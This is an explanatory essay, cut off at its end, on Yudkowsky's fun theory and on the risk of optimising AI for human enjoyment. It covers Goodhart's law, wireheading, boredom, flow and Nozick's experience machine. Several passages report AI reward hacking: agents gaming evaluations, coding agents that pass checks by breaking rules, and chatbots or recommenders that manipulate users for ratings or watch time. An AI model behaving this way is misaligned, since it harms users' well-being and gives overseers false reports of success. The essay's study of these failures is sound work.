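# Fun theory and the risk of optimising for human enjoyment

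## What fun theory asks and what it means to hack a reward

Fun theory is the study of what would make life worth living for people who already had everything they needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, set it out in a series of blog posts in December 2008 and January 2009. He wrote about imagined futures without hunger, illness or compulsory work, but the question also applies to technology closer to the present. Companies already run software that learns what holds people's attention, and developers may one day ask a far more capable system to give people as much enjoyment as it can. Such a system might learn to trigger the brain's reward systems while providing little that people enjoy or value.

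In an invented example, a woman spends Tuesday evening on a short-video feed and Thursday evening learning a song with two friends. On Tuesday she means to watch for ten minutes and stops after two hours. Several clips make her laugh, but by the next morning she can recall only two. On Thursday the three friends keep stumbling over the same chord change, the singer comes in early, and for much of an hour practising is more irritating than anything on the feed. By eleven they can play the whole song, though badly. The video company has a minute-by-minute record of Tuesday, but no one recorded Thursday. A week later she says she would rather repeat Thursday, though by then she has returned to the feed four times. Plenty of evenings on a feed go better than this one.

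### Where the theory came from

Yudkowsky's first attempt at fun theory was a web page, *Singularity Fun Theory* (January 2002). It opens with questions such as how much fun the universe contains and whether eternal life would be boring. The fear was that a mind that lived for a million years and kept getting smarter would run out of new things to do. His answer was a mind with an emotional stake in an ever-growing supply of problems new to it. He wanted this to work without "blissing out", by which he meant a mind simply turning up its own pleasure.

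The later posts began on 17 December 2008 and range much more widely. *The Fun Theory Sequence*, an index on LessWrong, the discussion site that now hosts them, lists 26. Yudkowsky had several motives for writing them. George Orwell had complained that writers could not describe a utopia in which anyone would want to live, and Yudkowsky thought that people would not work for a future they could not picture wanting. He also wanted to answer religious arguments that a benevolent God designed the present world. The motive that bears on AI is the last one listed in *Seq Rerun The Uses of Fun Theory*, part of a later LessWrong series revisiting the posts: human values are very complex, so building AIs that can play a good role in the future will take a correspondingly strong design effort.

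*Fun Theory*, LessWrong's reference entry, uses "fun" for everything that contributes to a fulfilled life, including aesthetic stimulation, pleasure, love, social interaction, learning and challenge. Amusement is a small part of that. The irritating hour on Thursday can count as fun in this sense, because the difficulty is part of what made the song worth learning. Yudkowsky's digest, *31 Laws of Fun* (26 January 2009), has an entry on people playing their own music and another warning that one great video game after another does not make a life story.

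*Artificial Fun* (Ziesche and Yampolskiy, 2016) uses the idea more narrowly. It takes Yudkowsky's term "fun space" to mean the space of activities that are not boring, and asks which parts of it different kinds of mind could reach. Her Tuesday may meet that standard, since the feed never bored her. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later wrote a book on the same subject, *Deep Utopia*. The *Book Review* on the blog Astral Codex Ten summarises the book's question as which problem remains after people have solved all the others.

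Yudkowsky also proposed a test for imagined futures. *Seq Rerun Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun* summarises it as picturing a typical moment of daily life ten years on, rather than the moment when the good news arrives ("You don't have to work anymore!"), which is what people tend to picture. For an endless supply of excellent clips, that means imagining the five-hundredth evening of watching them, rather than the moment when the idea sounds like good news to somebody tired.

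### Why the designer of a powerful AI would need an answer

Whoever builds a very capable system has to give it a goal, or a procedure for working one out. Yudkowsky rejects one obvious goal, making people happy. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he says that responsible builders would not write an AI that values "a bag of things" the programmers happen to think are good ideas, and his examples include libertarianism, socialism and making people happy.

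Yudkowsky gives his reasons most clearly in *Value is Fragile*, which he published on 29 January 2009, just after the fun theory posts. He imagines a mind with nearly all human values but no aversion to repetition, which replays one highly optimised experience until the end of time. A second mind has the feelings people most enjoy but doesn't care what the feelings are about. It feels as if it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. He also imagines the reverse, an agent that makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them. Enjoyment is therefore one of the things he thinks matter, and a designer goes wrong by treating it as the only one.

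Yudkowsky concludes from such cases that a future which does not inherit human values in detail will contain almost nothing of worth. The worry about optimising for enjoyment doesn't depend on a claim that strong. It requires only that a future could score well on a measure of enjoyment without being enjoyable, or be enjoyable but lack other things people care about. Designers can use fun theory to check simple targets. If a future could meet a target while failing most of the laws in *31 Laws of Fun*, the target is missing something. The laws are not a specification that an engineer could program, however. The essay is addressed to would-be authors and futurists, and Yudkowsky leaves satisfying all the laws at once "as an exercise to the reader".

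### Measuring enjoyment, and bypassing it

Enjoyment here means a positive experience felt while something is happening. Server logs don't record it directly, so anyone who wants to maximise it must use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they care about. For feeds the usual proxy is engagement, meaning recorded use of the service. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) lists time on the platform, clicks, shares, comments, return visits and session length, and observes that all of these are easy to measure and optimise. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the rule of thumb that a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once somebody optimises it strongly.

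In machine learning, a reward signal is the number that a system is trained to increase. In a brain, it is the activity that marks something as worth pursuing or repeating. This activity need not be pleasure, because wanting and liking depend on partly separate systems. Wireheading means producing a reward signal directly, without the events it normally indicates. The name comes from the image of a wire running into the brain's pleasure centre. Yudkowsky considered the idea in 2002, when he ranked ways that people with no need to eat might keep the pleasure of food. He called eating a million bags of crisps in a virtual world, without gaining weight, "very philosophically unenlightened", and thought working through every good meal there is was only slightly better. He ranked lowest switching on the sensation of good taste without any food, real or virtual, or skipping taste and switching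 on the pleasure centre.

The clips in Tuesday's feed existed, and some of them were funny, so watching them was not wireheading. A feed works through the senses and has to give the brain some event to respond to, which makes it harder than with wireheading to tell when the response is greater than the event warrants.

### Two uses of "reward hacking"

Writers on AI mostly use "reward hacking" for something machines do. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) defines it as an AI agent exploiting gaps in its evaluation to score highly without doing what the people it works for wanted. It also describes a pattern in which developers patch one trick and another appears along a dimension they were not monitoring. Programming provides clear cases in which nobody's pleasure is involved. ImpossibleBench, a test described in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026),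 gives coding agents tasks whose automatic checks contradict the written instructions, so an agent can pass every check only by breaking a rule.

The other use concerns people, and it is the one behind the worry about fun. A product triggers a person's reward system without supplying the benefits that normally come with the reward. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a policy paper on systems that learn by trial and error, described social media as "hacking" its users in this way, with compulsive cycles replacing entertainment and company.

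Machine reward hacking can cause human reward hacking. Suppose a video company wants its viewers to have a good time and trains its recommendation algorithm on minutes watched. The algorithm learns to serve more of the kinds of clip that hold people longest. Some of these clips are good, but others hold people by ending just before the payoff or making them angry. Minutes watched doesn't distinguish between the two, so the algorithm can raise its score by exploiting viewers' reactions without giving them a good time. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) call the conversational version "social reward hacking", in which a chatbot uses social and emotional cues to win good ratings or longer conversations at the expense of the user's long-term well-being.

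Whether the algorithm in this story has hacked its reward depends on whose aim counts as the real one. If the company only wanted minutes, the software did its job. *Architectural Wisdom* takes roughly that view of social media, where the optimiser "discovers what the objective rewards" and the fault lies in the objective. The effect on the person on the sofa is the same either way, and a slot machine can do the same thing to a gambler without a learning algorithm.

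### The argument in five steps

The central worry can be set out as four premises and a conclusion.

1. Developers optimise systems on what they can measure.
2. The measured signs of enjoyment can rise without enjoyment.
3. Enjoyment can rise without the other things people value, such as achievement, friendship or truth.
4. Strong optimisation tends to find the cases in which these things come apart.
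5. So an AI with the instruction to maximise enjoyment may supply neither the enjoyment nor the other things.

Developers optimise what they can measure, in video feeds and well beyond them. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) points out that chatbot training relies heavily on ratings and on comparisons between pairs of answers, and so assumes that what users prefer in the moment is a reliable guide to what will benefit them. Some developers use live behaviour directly. According to *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), Han and colleagues in 2025 trained a model to predict whether real users would react positively to a reply, and reported a gain in live use along with pressure towards reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that truthfulness, helpfulness and safety each have many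 sides and depend on context. Training reduces them to something like a single score, so some loss of detail seems unavoidable.

The two premises about divergence require only that it be possible. A made-up example shows how easily it can happen. Suppose the feed can show the viewer either forty minutes of clips that she would rate 7 out of 10 or two hours of clips that she would rate 2. The second option triples her viewing time but cuts her average enjoyment by more than two thirds. Her total enjoyment, calculated as rating times minutes, also drops from 280 to 240. An algorithm scored on minutes watched will still choose the two hours.

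That pair of evenings also fits the formal definition of a hackable proxy. A policy is any rule by which a system chooses its actions, and a proxy is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true objective. A 2022 theorem by Skalse and colleagues covers the full range of policies, including those that choose partly at random. It shows that a proxy is hackable unless it ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does, or unless one of the two is constant, meaning it scores all policies equally. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites the theorem but mentions only the exception for constants, which makes its summary a little too strong. Other safe proxies can also exist when the system chooses from a short fixed list of policies. Minutes watched, however, is very unlikely to rank all possible feeds exactly as enjoyment would.

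The theorem cannot show that training will find the bad policy, so the argument depends mostly on the premise about strong optimisation, which rests on experiments. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* cites work by Pan and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues for the finding that reward hacking increases with stronger optimisation of an imperfect proxy. Mild optimisation of a feed, such as dropping only the clips that everyone swipes away within a second, probably raises watch time and enjoyment together. The premise applies later, when the easy improvements have run out and the remaining ways to increase watch time have less to do with enjoyment.

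The conclusion describes a possibility and is not a finding about any particular app. It is useful in practice because it helps show what better measurement would and would not fix. If an engineer built a perfect enjoyment meter and trained the system on its readings, the system would favour the short, good evening over the long, dull one. But it would still have no reason to prefer a viewer who had learned a song with her friends to one who had an equally pleasant feeling of having done so.

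### Attraction without enjoyment, enjoyment without further value

The argument therefore involves two separate gaps. In attraction without enjoyment, a person is drawn to something and keeps at it without enjoying it to the same degree, like a viewer who is still scrolling in the second hour through a feed that stopped pleasing her in the first. In enjoyment without further value, the pleasure is real, but other things the person cares about are missing. Yudkowsky's example of a mind that feels it has made a discovery is an extreme case. A mild case would be a person who enjoys every clip she watches, but whose evenings of watching clips gradually replace evenings with friends.

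Attraction without enjoyment and enjoyment without further value call for different evidence. To show the first, a researcher has to compare what people do, or feel pulled to do, with how it feels to them at the time. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, in trials with 3,534 people. They found that over four weeks the appeal of a chatbot that sought a relationship with its users declined while signs of attachment to it grew. Even an accurate measure of pleasure could not establish enjoyment without further value. A researcher would also need to know what actually happened (whether anyone learned the song, whether the friends still meet) and whether people would endorse the trade on informed, unhurried reflection. Part of the question is philosophical, since someone who believes only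 pleasure matters will deny that anything is missing.

Regret doesn't reliably show which gap caused it. If the viewer says on Wednesday that Tuesday was a waste, she may mean that the clips gave her little pleasure, or that she enjoyed them a lot but gained nothing else from them. A survey that records only whether people wish they had spent less time on an app will not distinguish these two complaints.

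## What makes an activity fun, according to fun theory

Someone who calls a pleasant evening wasted is judging it by something besides pleasure. Six of the conditions in Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* suggest what else might matter, and they apply to a single activity as well as to a whole future. The activity should pose a challenge worth meeting, teach something new, leave room to improve, use the person's own abilities, have lasting consequences and involve other real minds. He gives a separate reason for each, and some are much stronger than others.

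### Challenge worth meeting

Yudkowsky argues that challenge is part of what makes an activity fun. He starts from the familiar prediction that machines will do all the work and people will spend their time on computer games. Games also contain difficult tasks, so programmers would write software that takes over when a player gets stuck. It would be simpler to make the games easy, and eventually a player would just look at a screen that reads "YOU WIN" forever. Hardly anyone wants that, so the difficulty must have been part of what players wanted. He suggests that people who dream of abolishing work should instead try to replace low-quality work with high-quality work.

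Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways to value a project. A valuation over "3D" states considers only the state of the world at the end, such as whether a climber is on the summit. A valuation over "4D" states considers the whole sequence of states from start to end, with time as the extra dimension. A climber and a helicopter passenger can reach the same summit through very different sequences. Goals that concern only the end state run out as people achieve them, so for a very long life he wants goals that are good to pursue as well as good to satisfy.

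One reader objected that memories are physical, so the final state already contains a record of the climb. This objection works only if the memories are accurate. If somebody implanted a perfect memory of climbing in the passenger, the final states would match, and we could favour the real climb only by valuing the whole sequence of events. A pill that simulates scientific discovery raises the same puzzle about whether we should favour the real activity.

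Yudkowsky thinks the destination sometimes matters more than the journey. A researcher who has spent twenty years on a cure for cancer should still buy a finished cure if an alien offers it for thirty dollars, because the suffering of even one patient outweighs the fun of solving the problem. When nobody suffers from the delay, he wants the challenge to be real. A race, for example, should have real opponents and a real chance of losing, and the runner should rely on their own skill.

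A reader who had played just over 1,000 hours of *World of Warcraft* in three years gave a less flattering explanation of why games please people. The goals are clear, progress only goes up, and the trickle of points, gold and items seemed to this player "akin to wireheading". Playing well also took strategy, but the game attracted people who played badly too. The same game can therefore challenge some players with hard problems while others enjoy mostly the rewards.

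### Novelty that teaches

*Complex Novelty* (December 2008) starts with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who lives as software and can alter his own tastes. He has written comic operas and proved new results in group theory, a branch of algebra. Now he carves table legs, 162,329 so far, and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Yudkowsky finds this horrifying. Peer learned nothing from the latest leg that he hadn't learned from the earlier ones, and a mind that changes so little is "scarcely experiencing time".

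Yudkowsky's contrasting example is a Rubik's Cube. A novice who works one out discovers that a fixed sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone, and that some arrangements can't be reached. A second scrambled cube may still be hard, but solving it reveals less, and even a larger cube adds less than the first one did. He writes that learning is fun but also uses up fun.

This seems to favour stupidity, since a slow learner would run out of fun later. He replies that fun problems lie between the trivial and the impossible, and that learning makes old problems dull but brings others within reach. Somebody who has solved the Rubik's Cube, for example, will find group theory easier to invent. He also expects the supply of fun problems to grow with the size of the mind, N. Even if it grew only as N², while the problems a mind could represent grew as 2^N, he thinks there would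 be more fun than anyone could get through before wanting a bigger mind. At N = 20, that is 400 fun problems among about a million. These growth rates are illustrations that nobody has measured.

Yudkowsky looked to mathematics for a hint that deep surprises never run out. The busy beaver numbers give the longest time that a simple computing machine with a given number of states can run before it halts. No single procedure computes them all. When Yudkowsky wrote, mathematicians had proved the first four and believed the fifth to be 47,176,870, which an online collaboration confirmed in 2024. He called the analogy suggestive but not conclusive, and he expected readers to object that studying such numbers was no way to spend eternity.

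Yudkowsky said he might carve one table leg if he could learn something from it. A commenter asked why he wouldn't carve four and have a table. The question is fair, because people enjoy making useful things long after they have learned how.

### The boredom argument

*In Praise of Boredom* (January 2009) examines where the desire for novelty comes from. People don't tire of breathing or thinking, but they do tire of playing the same level of *Super Mario Brothers*, even if its colours change slightly. Yudkowsky concludes that people want novelty at a middle level, between processes too basic to vary and broad activities, like thinking, that already allow endless variety.

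People may have evolved to feel boredom because it made them explore. Anyone who chooses repeatedly among options of unknown quality has to divide their time between exploring, which means trying options to learn how good they are, and exploiting, which means using the best one found so far. Yudkowsky thinks an intelligent agent need not get bored, because an efficient agent explores only while it expects the benefits of searching to outweigh the effort. His example is an AI that wants only paperclips. It searches hard for better methods at first, searches less as the returns diminish, and finally uses the best method over and over. If he is right, efficiency doesn't explain why people want a steady supply of new things. People now value novelty for its own sake, and an AI that didn't would have no reason to keep the future varied.

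Suppose an optimiser has 1,000 evenings to fill and three activities to choose from. It tries each one ten times and finds that cards average 6 out of 10 for enjoyment, cooking 7 and films 8. It then chooses films for the remaining 970 evenings, bringing the total to 980 evenings of films. If the ratings never change, this schedule scores 7,970 points, against 7,000 for an even rotation, so the optimiser has done well on this measure.

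A real person's ratings would fall with repetition. If each further repeat took 0.01 off an activity's rating, an optimiser that kept measuring would start alternating films with cooking after 100 more films. It would later bring back cards, and by the thousandth evening all three ratings would have fallen to about 3.8. It would have had good reason to look for a fourth activity long before then. So an optimiser can supply variety without valuing it, as long as the person it serves still gets bored.

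It could also remove the boredom. In *Interpersonal Entanglement* (January 2009) Yudkowsky recalls a friend who wanted to spend a million years having sex with artificial "catgirls". When Yudkowsky said he would get bored, the friend answered that he would modify his brain so that he didn't. With boredom gone, films would stay at 8 and the 970 repeats would again be the best plan. Yudkowsky's argument needs people to object even then, and many probably would, but this is a judgement about values that no calculation of enjoyment can settle. (Two years later the friend changed his mind.)

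Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on these posts, thought Yudkowsky had drawn the wrong lesson. Tyler argued that any efficient learner in a mostly unexplored space avoids sampling the same region repeatedly, and that boredom serves this purpose. In his view, the paperclip maker stops exploring only because Yudkowsky gave it a space it could exhaust. Tyler later reported that Yudkowsky had said in a recording that ideal decision-makers do converge on one solution to the trade-off, but that it leads to a future people would find boring and worthless. Tyler complained that Yudkowsky had asserted this with little argument.

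The economist Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that even an optimal agent choosing repeatedly among fixed options can settle permanently on one, sometimes the worse one, if later rewards count for less. That supports Yudkowsky. When the options keep changing, it is worth continuing to check them, which supports Tyler. Even then, a paperclip maker would be looking for better ways to make paperclips, so the variety it produced needn't include anything a person would enjoy. Tyler's objection weakens the claim that efficient agents end in repetition, but it doesn't show that their exploring would give people interesting lives.

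The economist Robin Hanson questioned whether this concept of boredom was human or just Yudkowsky's own, since many people seem happy to keep winning in the same way year after year. He suggested that when people do seek novelty, such as a new car or a promotion, they want it as a sign of status and do not expect to learn from it. Another commenter pointed to people who play *Mario Kart* thousands of times with great enjoyment.

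Defenders answered that such players may notice finer details each time, or that playing with friends makes every game different. *Fun Theory in EverQuest* (2018) describes something similar in an online game where groups spent much of their time grinding (repeating fights for experience points and loot). The dungeons varied, but the rhythm of play stayed the same, and the groups were single-minded about their shared goals. A sceptic replied that if "novelty" covers watching the same film again, the word has lost its ordinary meaning. The sceptic has a point, because the claim that fun requires learning explains nothing unless defenders can name a repeated pleasure that would count against it. They could make the claim testable by predicting that enjoyment of *Mario Kart* will fade once a player stops improving, even when playing with the same friends.

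### Improvement, one's own abilities and lasting consequences

Yudkowsky also wants each person's life to keep getting better, because people get used to what they have. A month after buying a sports car, the owner hardly notices it. Contented animals had little evolutionary advantage. He is reluctant to remove this tendency to adapt because that seems to him close to removing boredom, so in *Continuous Improvement* (January 2009) he asks whether life could improve faster than people adjust. One commenter thought he had confused boredom with habituation. A bored person is tired of reading the same book every day, while a habituated person gets a new book every day and no longer feels any excitement. A feed that never repeats a clip prevents this kind of boredom but may do nothing to prevent habituation.

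Yudkowsky's condition about abilities is that people should do things for themselves, with their own brains and bodies or with tools they understand how to build, and grow stronger over time. Hunter-gatherers strung their own bows and wove their own baskets, whereas imagined futures offer people more and more buttons that do less and less comprehensible things. Readers pointed out that nobody designs their own muscles or brain. He answered that one contest can be purer than another even if no contest is completely pure. This makes the condition a matter of degree. A strict version would exclude most guitarists, because few of them could build a guitar.

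Yudkowsky uses his own experience of video games to explain why consequences should last. Some games have made him cry, but none has moved him as much as significantly helping one real person. Once he puts a game away, what happened in it has no further effect on his life. Human emotions evolved to respond most strongly to events with large effects on survival and reproduction, such as falling in love or being chased by a tiger. He therefore argues that a life of disconnected episodes would leave people emotionally uninvolved, even if every episode was difficult and new.

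A designer could try to fix this by altering people to feel more strongly about isolated games. Yudkowsky rejects this, because attaching strong feelings to whatever is easy to supply gives up on a good life and only maximises happiness. He would instead start with events that matter over a whole life, such as creating a child, and strengthen people's feelings about those. Gamers among his readers thought he had underrated games. One still winced at irrational decisions in recorded matches from many years before, and others mentioned online worlds that continue after a player logs off. Something lasts in each of these cases, so the replies count against his description of games more than against the condition.

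### Other real minds

Relationships are complex because other people's brains are among the most complicated things anyone deals with, and because people smile and wince along with someone they love. In *Interpersonal Entanglement*, Yudkowsky uses this to argue against artificial romantic partners with no inner experience. Replacing human lovers with them would move pleasure from the most complex kind of fun people have to something simpler. He imagines men and women retreating to partners built to suit them and having nothing more to do with each other. He admits that ordinary relationships can be needlessly frustrating, but would rather nudge people's desires and behaviour a little closer together.

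But complexity alone can't support the whole argument. A commenter compared artificial partners with chess computers, which have no experiences but can give the world's best player a harder game than any human. An unconscious partner might be just as demanding as a human one. Yudkowsky also needs the premise that it matters whether the partner is conscious. He accepts this elsewhere, where he says that a person may care whether a lover is a real human being or a convincing chatbot, even if the person can't tell. He ends the post by conceding that he can't quite argue that his wish for humanity to stay together should bind anyone who doesn't share it.

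### Flow, learning and striving play

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi reached part of this account by a different route, starting with interviews of rock climbers, chess players, dancers and surgeons about activities they found absorbing. They described a state he called flow, in which a task stretches a person's skill without exceeding it, the goals are clear and feedback is immediate. People get bored when a task is too easy and anxious when it is too hard, so the range of difficulty that produces flow is much like Yudkowsky's band between the trivial and the impossible.

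Flow also has the best evidence of the three accounts here. In a study published in 1989, Csikszentmihalyi and Judith LeFevre had 78 working adults report their activities and feelings at random moments for a week. People felt better on most measures when challenge and skill were both high, and this made more difference than whether they were at work or at leisure. Most of these moments came at work, yet people were more motivated during leisure, whatever the quality of the experience. This is relevant to attraction without enjoyment because people's motivation did not follow how good they felt. The study relied on self-reports and could not show that challenge caused the good feelings. Flow does not require lasting consequences or other people, so it supports only part of Yudkowsky's list.

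The game designer Raph Koster argued in *A Theory of Fun for Game Design* (2004) that fun in games comes from learning patterns. Noughts and crosses, for example, delights small children until they see that careful play always ends in a draw. People also soon lose interest in a game if they can't find any pattern in it. Koster based his theory mainly on his experience as a designer and on general reading about how the mind works, rather than on experiments.

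Researchers who build curious machines have found that a program rewarded for finding things it can't predict may get stuck in front of a television showing static, which is always unpredictable but teaches it nothing. A common remedy is to reward the program for improving its predictions, which is close to what Yudkowsky means by novelty. This shows that a learner can be surprised without learning anything, though a program's curiosity is weak evidence about human pleasure.

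In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen contrasts playing because you want to win with "striving play", in which you take on the aim of winning because you want the struggle. In Twister, the fun comes when everybody falls over, but only if they were trying to stay up. Nguyen argues from examples like this, which show that a person can sincerely pursue a goal without much valuing its achievement. This supports Yudkowsky on valuing the whole course of an activity, but it is hard to reconcile with the demand for lasting consequences, because a striving player can drop the goal when the game ends and lose nothing by it.

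### The feed and the song

The two invented evenings, one on a video feed and one learning a song with friends, come out very differently.

| Condition | Tuesday on the feed | Thursday with the song |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Swiping takes no skill | The chord change is hard but within reach |
| Novelty that teaches | Every clip is new, but she remembers two | The friends learn a song |
| Improvement | She is no better at anything afterwards | By eleven they can play it through |
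| Own abilities | An algorithm chooses and strangers perform | They make the music themselves |
| Lasting consequences | Little remains apart from the viewing record | They can play the song again |
| Other real minds | Real people made the clips but can't respond to her | Three people have to adjust to one another |

In the novelty row, whether a feed offers novelty in Yudkowsky's sense depends on what the viewer learns. A feed supplies a new clip every few seconds, so by a simple count it has far more novelty than a single song. But a viewer learns little new from fifty clips built around the same joke, which makes them similar to the *Mario* level with different colours.

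The comparison is also unfair, because one evening was idle and the other well chosen. If the woman had used the feed to find three lessons on that chord change, tried each of them and sent the best to her friends, Tuesday would have met most of the conditions. If the trio had again played a song they had mastered years ago, Thursday would have done badly on challenge and novelty, though they might have loved it. The conditions can be used to assess what a person does with a product, but not whether the product itself is good or how much the person enjoys using it.

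### The objection from differing tastes

Alicorn (2012), in *Local Ordinances of Fun*, goes through Yudkowsky's list of laws and finds much she would hate. One law says that people should look forward to improvements without knowing exactly what they will be, and her entire response to it is a scream. She likes to look up plots on Wikipedia, and once stopped a television programme midway because a friend wouldn't tell her what was coming. She sees no reason why an excellent life has to keep getting better. She also questions the law about doing things for oneself, asking what would happen if she wanted to play the flute now but had scheduled whittling one for century seventeen. That law seems to her to leave out gifts and the division of labour.

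Yudkowsky's examples suggest a particular temperament. He plays computer games by trying to kill every monster and collect every experience point, and his example of a revelation is a mathematical puzzle. To argue for surprises, he described two worlds, one where older people openly discuss the abilities that come with age and one where they refuse to. He found the second more alive. Richard Kennaway, replying to Alicorn, preferred the first and thought real life already held enough surprises. Another reader was startled that anyone would choose the second.

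Some of this disagreement is about details. Alicorn sings, cooks, writes fiction and plans to make her own butter one day. She objects to somebody else deciding which challenges she must meet and in what order. A friend who discussed surprises with her said that unexpected blueberries at a farmers' market were welcome but an unexpected present was not. So the conditions might still hold in a more general form, in which people want challenges they choose and surprises of kinds they like. This version would fit more people but give a designer less guidance.

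Alicorn's strongest point is about power. If an AI's builders had it withhold whatever broke their laws of fun, people who missed something would know that somebody had decided they couldn't have it. Vladimir Nesov gave the best reply. He wrote that the posts train readers to notice what is wrong with proposed utopias and are not rules for an AI to enforce. He argued that any short list would have flaws like the ones Alicorn found, so builders should give an AI a way to work out what the rules should be. That answers the charge that Yudkowsky wanted to impose his tastes on everyone, but the AI would still have to find out what each person's tastes are.

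Another commenter, taw, suggested looking at the internet, arguing that it offers so much choice at so little cost that it reveals a lot about what people like. For example, taw said that people in a real utopia would want hundreds of hours of kitten videos, though people in literary utopias never watch any. When someone asked whether heavier internet users are happier, taw admitted that this was hard to answer. The stock reply is that people wouldn't use the internet if it didn't make them happier, but a third commenter pointed out that this doesn't explain addiction.

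## Whether pleasure would be enough if it were real

Most of those disagreements were about what people enjoy. Yudkowsky had earlier argued with the futurist Greg Stock about whether any amount of enjoyment would be enough, an exchange he describes in his November 2007 blog post *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. Stock had predicted in a talk that the joy of scientific discovery would soon be replaced by pills that simulate it. Afterwards, Yudkowsky told Stock that such pills were probably possible but that he wouldn't take one. Stock replied that they would be so much more fun that real research couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible, and said he would therefore make sure never to take them.

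Both men accepted that the pill might give more pleasure than science, but they disagreed about whether that was a good enough reason to take it. The joy it gives is real and plentiful, so this is not a case of attraction without enjoyment. If something is wrong with taking the pill, the reason must be that other things are missing.

### Why Yudkowsky refused

Yudkowsky concedes to Stock's side that people tend to do what makes them happy, and that moralists have often gone wrong by caring about other things. Legislators who outlawed oral sex, for example, would have done better to let people do whatever they enjoyed. But he denies that happiness is the only reason people have for acting. If he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post, one result is less pain, but he may have taken it mainly to get the post written. Anyone who wants to reduce all value to happiness has to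 show that happiness is the only result that ever counts, not just that it is usually one of the results, or even that it is always the most important one.

He also argues that people who cared only about happiness would treat their friends as a means of getting a warm glow. This is a good objection to the claim that people pursue only their own happiness, but not to the view that everybody's happiness matters and nothing else does. Someone who holds that view can buy a friend a present purely for the friend's sake, and would recommend the pill for the same reason.

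Neither argument shows that anything besides happiness does matter. For that, Yudkowsky relies on his reactions to particular cases. He would not value a screensaver that made beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody ever saw them. He also doesn't think it is enough for the pill to give somebody the joy of a discovery they haven't made. He concludes that full value needs both a real discovery and a person who enjoys it. He thinks similarly about love, as in his objection to artificial partners. He thinks so about freedom too, because it would matter to him whether people had reached a good future by their own efforts or a hidden "puppet master" had arranged it.

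The phrase "full value" leaves open how much the joy is worth without the discovery. If it is worth nearly as much, enough joy could make up for the missing discovery, and Stock would have a case. Yudkowsky's examples show that he wants both, but not how much pleasure he should be willing to give up to get both.

In the comments on *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, one reader also objected that Yudkowsky had stopped asking "why?" too soon. If Yudkowsky values discovery and somebody else doesn't, the reader said, it must be because valuing it makes him happy. The reader admitted that this makes happiness the final goal by definition. But if "happiness" means whatever a person is ultimately after, then Yudkowsky was pursuing happiness when he turned the pill down, and the claim that happiness is the final goal no longer gives anyone a reason to take it.

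Another reader doubted that the pill could work at all. The taker would search their memory for an accomplishment and find none, and the joy might then collapse. A better pill would also have to give the taker a false memory of making a discovery, which would make it similar to Robert Nozick's more famous experience machine.

### Nozick's experience machine

In "The Experience Machine", a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Neuropsychologists would stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes on your head. You would choose your experiences in advance from a large library. In the 1974 version, you would come out every two years to choose more. In a 1989 version, you would stay in for life and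 forget that you had ever entered. Other people could use machines too, so nobody outside would need your help.

His argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. If the only thing that makes a life go well is how it feels from the inside, then a life in the machine would be at least as good as any life outside it.
2. Most people would refuse to enter, even if they knew that the machine worked and that nobody else needed them.
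3. The best explanation of their refusal is that something besides experience is good for them.
4. So the way a life feels from the inside is probably not the only thing that makes it go well.

The word "probably" is needed because people can value things that aren't good in themselves. Most people value wealth, but that doesn't show that wealth is good for its own sake, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Experience Machine* points out. The argument is an inference to the best explanation, so it fails if there is a better explanation of why people refuse. Nozick's own explanation was that people want to be a certain kind of person. Philosophy Break's *Does Nozick's Experience Machine Refute Hedonism?* quotes a passage in which he calls somebody floating in the tank "an indeterminate blob", who is neither courageous nor kind, and describes plugging in as a kind of suicide.

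### Three theories of well-being

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how good a person's life is for that person. Theories of it usually fall into three families. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain ultimately matter for well-being. Desire-satisfaction theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that several things are good for people whether or not they want them, typically including pleasure, friendship, knowledge and achievement. The theories have different implications for the pill, the machine and the invented evening on a video feed.

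| Theory | The pill | The machine | The evening on the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Take it if it brings more pleasure over a lifetime | Enter on the same condition | Good if she enjoys it more than what she would have done instead |
| Desire satisfaction | Refuse it if you want to discover something, take it if you want only the feeling | Stay out if you want a real life | Good if it gives her what she wants, bad if she wanted to stop after ten minutes |
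| Objective list | It supplies pleasure but no knowledge or achievement | It supplies pleasure but no real friends | Depends on what she learns and whom it keeps her from seeing |

Each theory has an awkward case to explain. On a desire theory, most people should stay out of the machine because they want real lives, but the minority who would like to go in should do so. *The Experience Machine* (Bramble, 2016) questions the usual view that the thought experiment causes trouble only for hedonists. Desire theorists also have to decide which desires count. The woman on the feed wants to see the next clip and also wants to have stopped an hour ago. Many desire theorists would count what she would want if she were informed and thinking calmly. Objective-list theorists must explain how friendship can be good for a hermit who has never wanted any. Yudkowsky combines parts of these theories, since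 he wants the discovery to be real and somebody to enjoy it.

All three theories concern what is good for one person, but Yudkowsky was asking a wider question about where to steer the future. A hedonist about well-being could still refuse the pill, because a real discovery might cure other people's illnesses. Nozick tried to exclude such reasons by letting everyone use a machine. One of the main disputes is whether readers manage to ignore those reasons.

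### The hedonists' explanation of why people refuse

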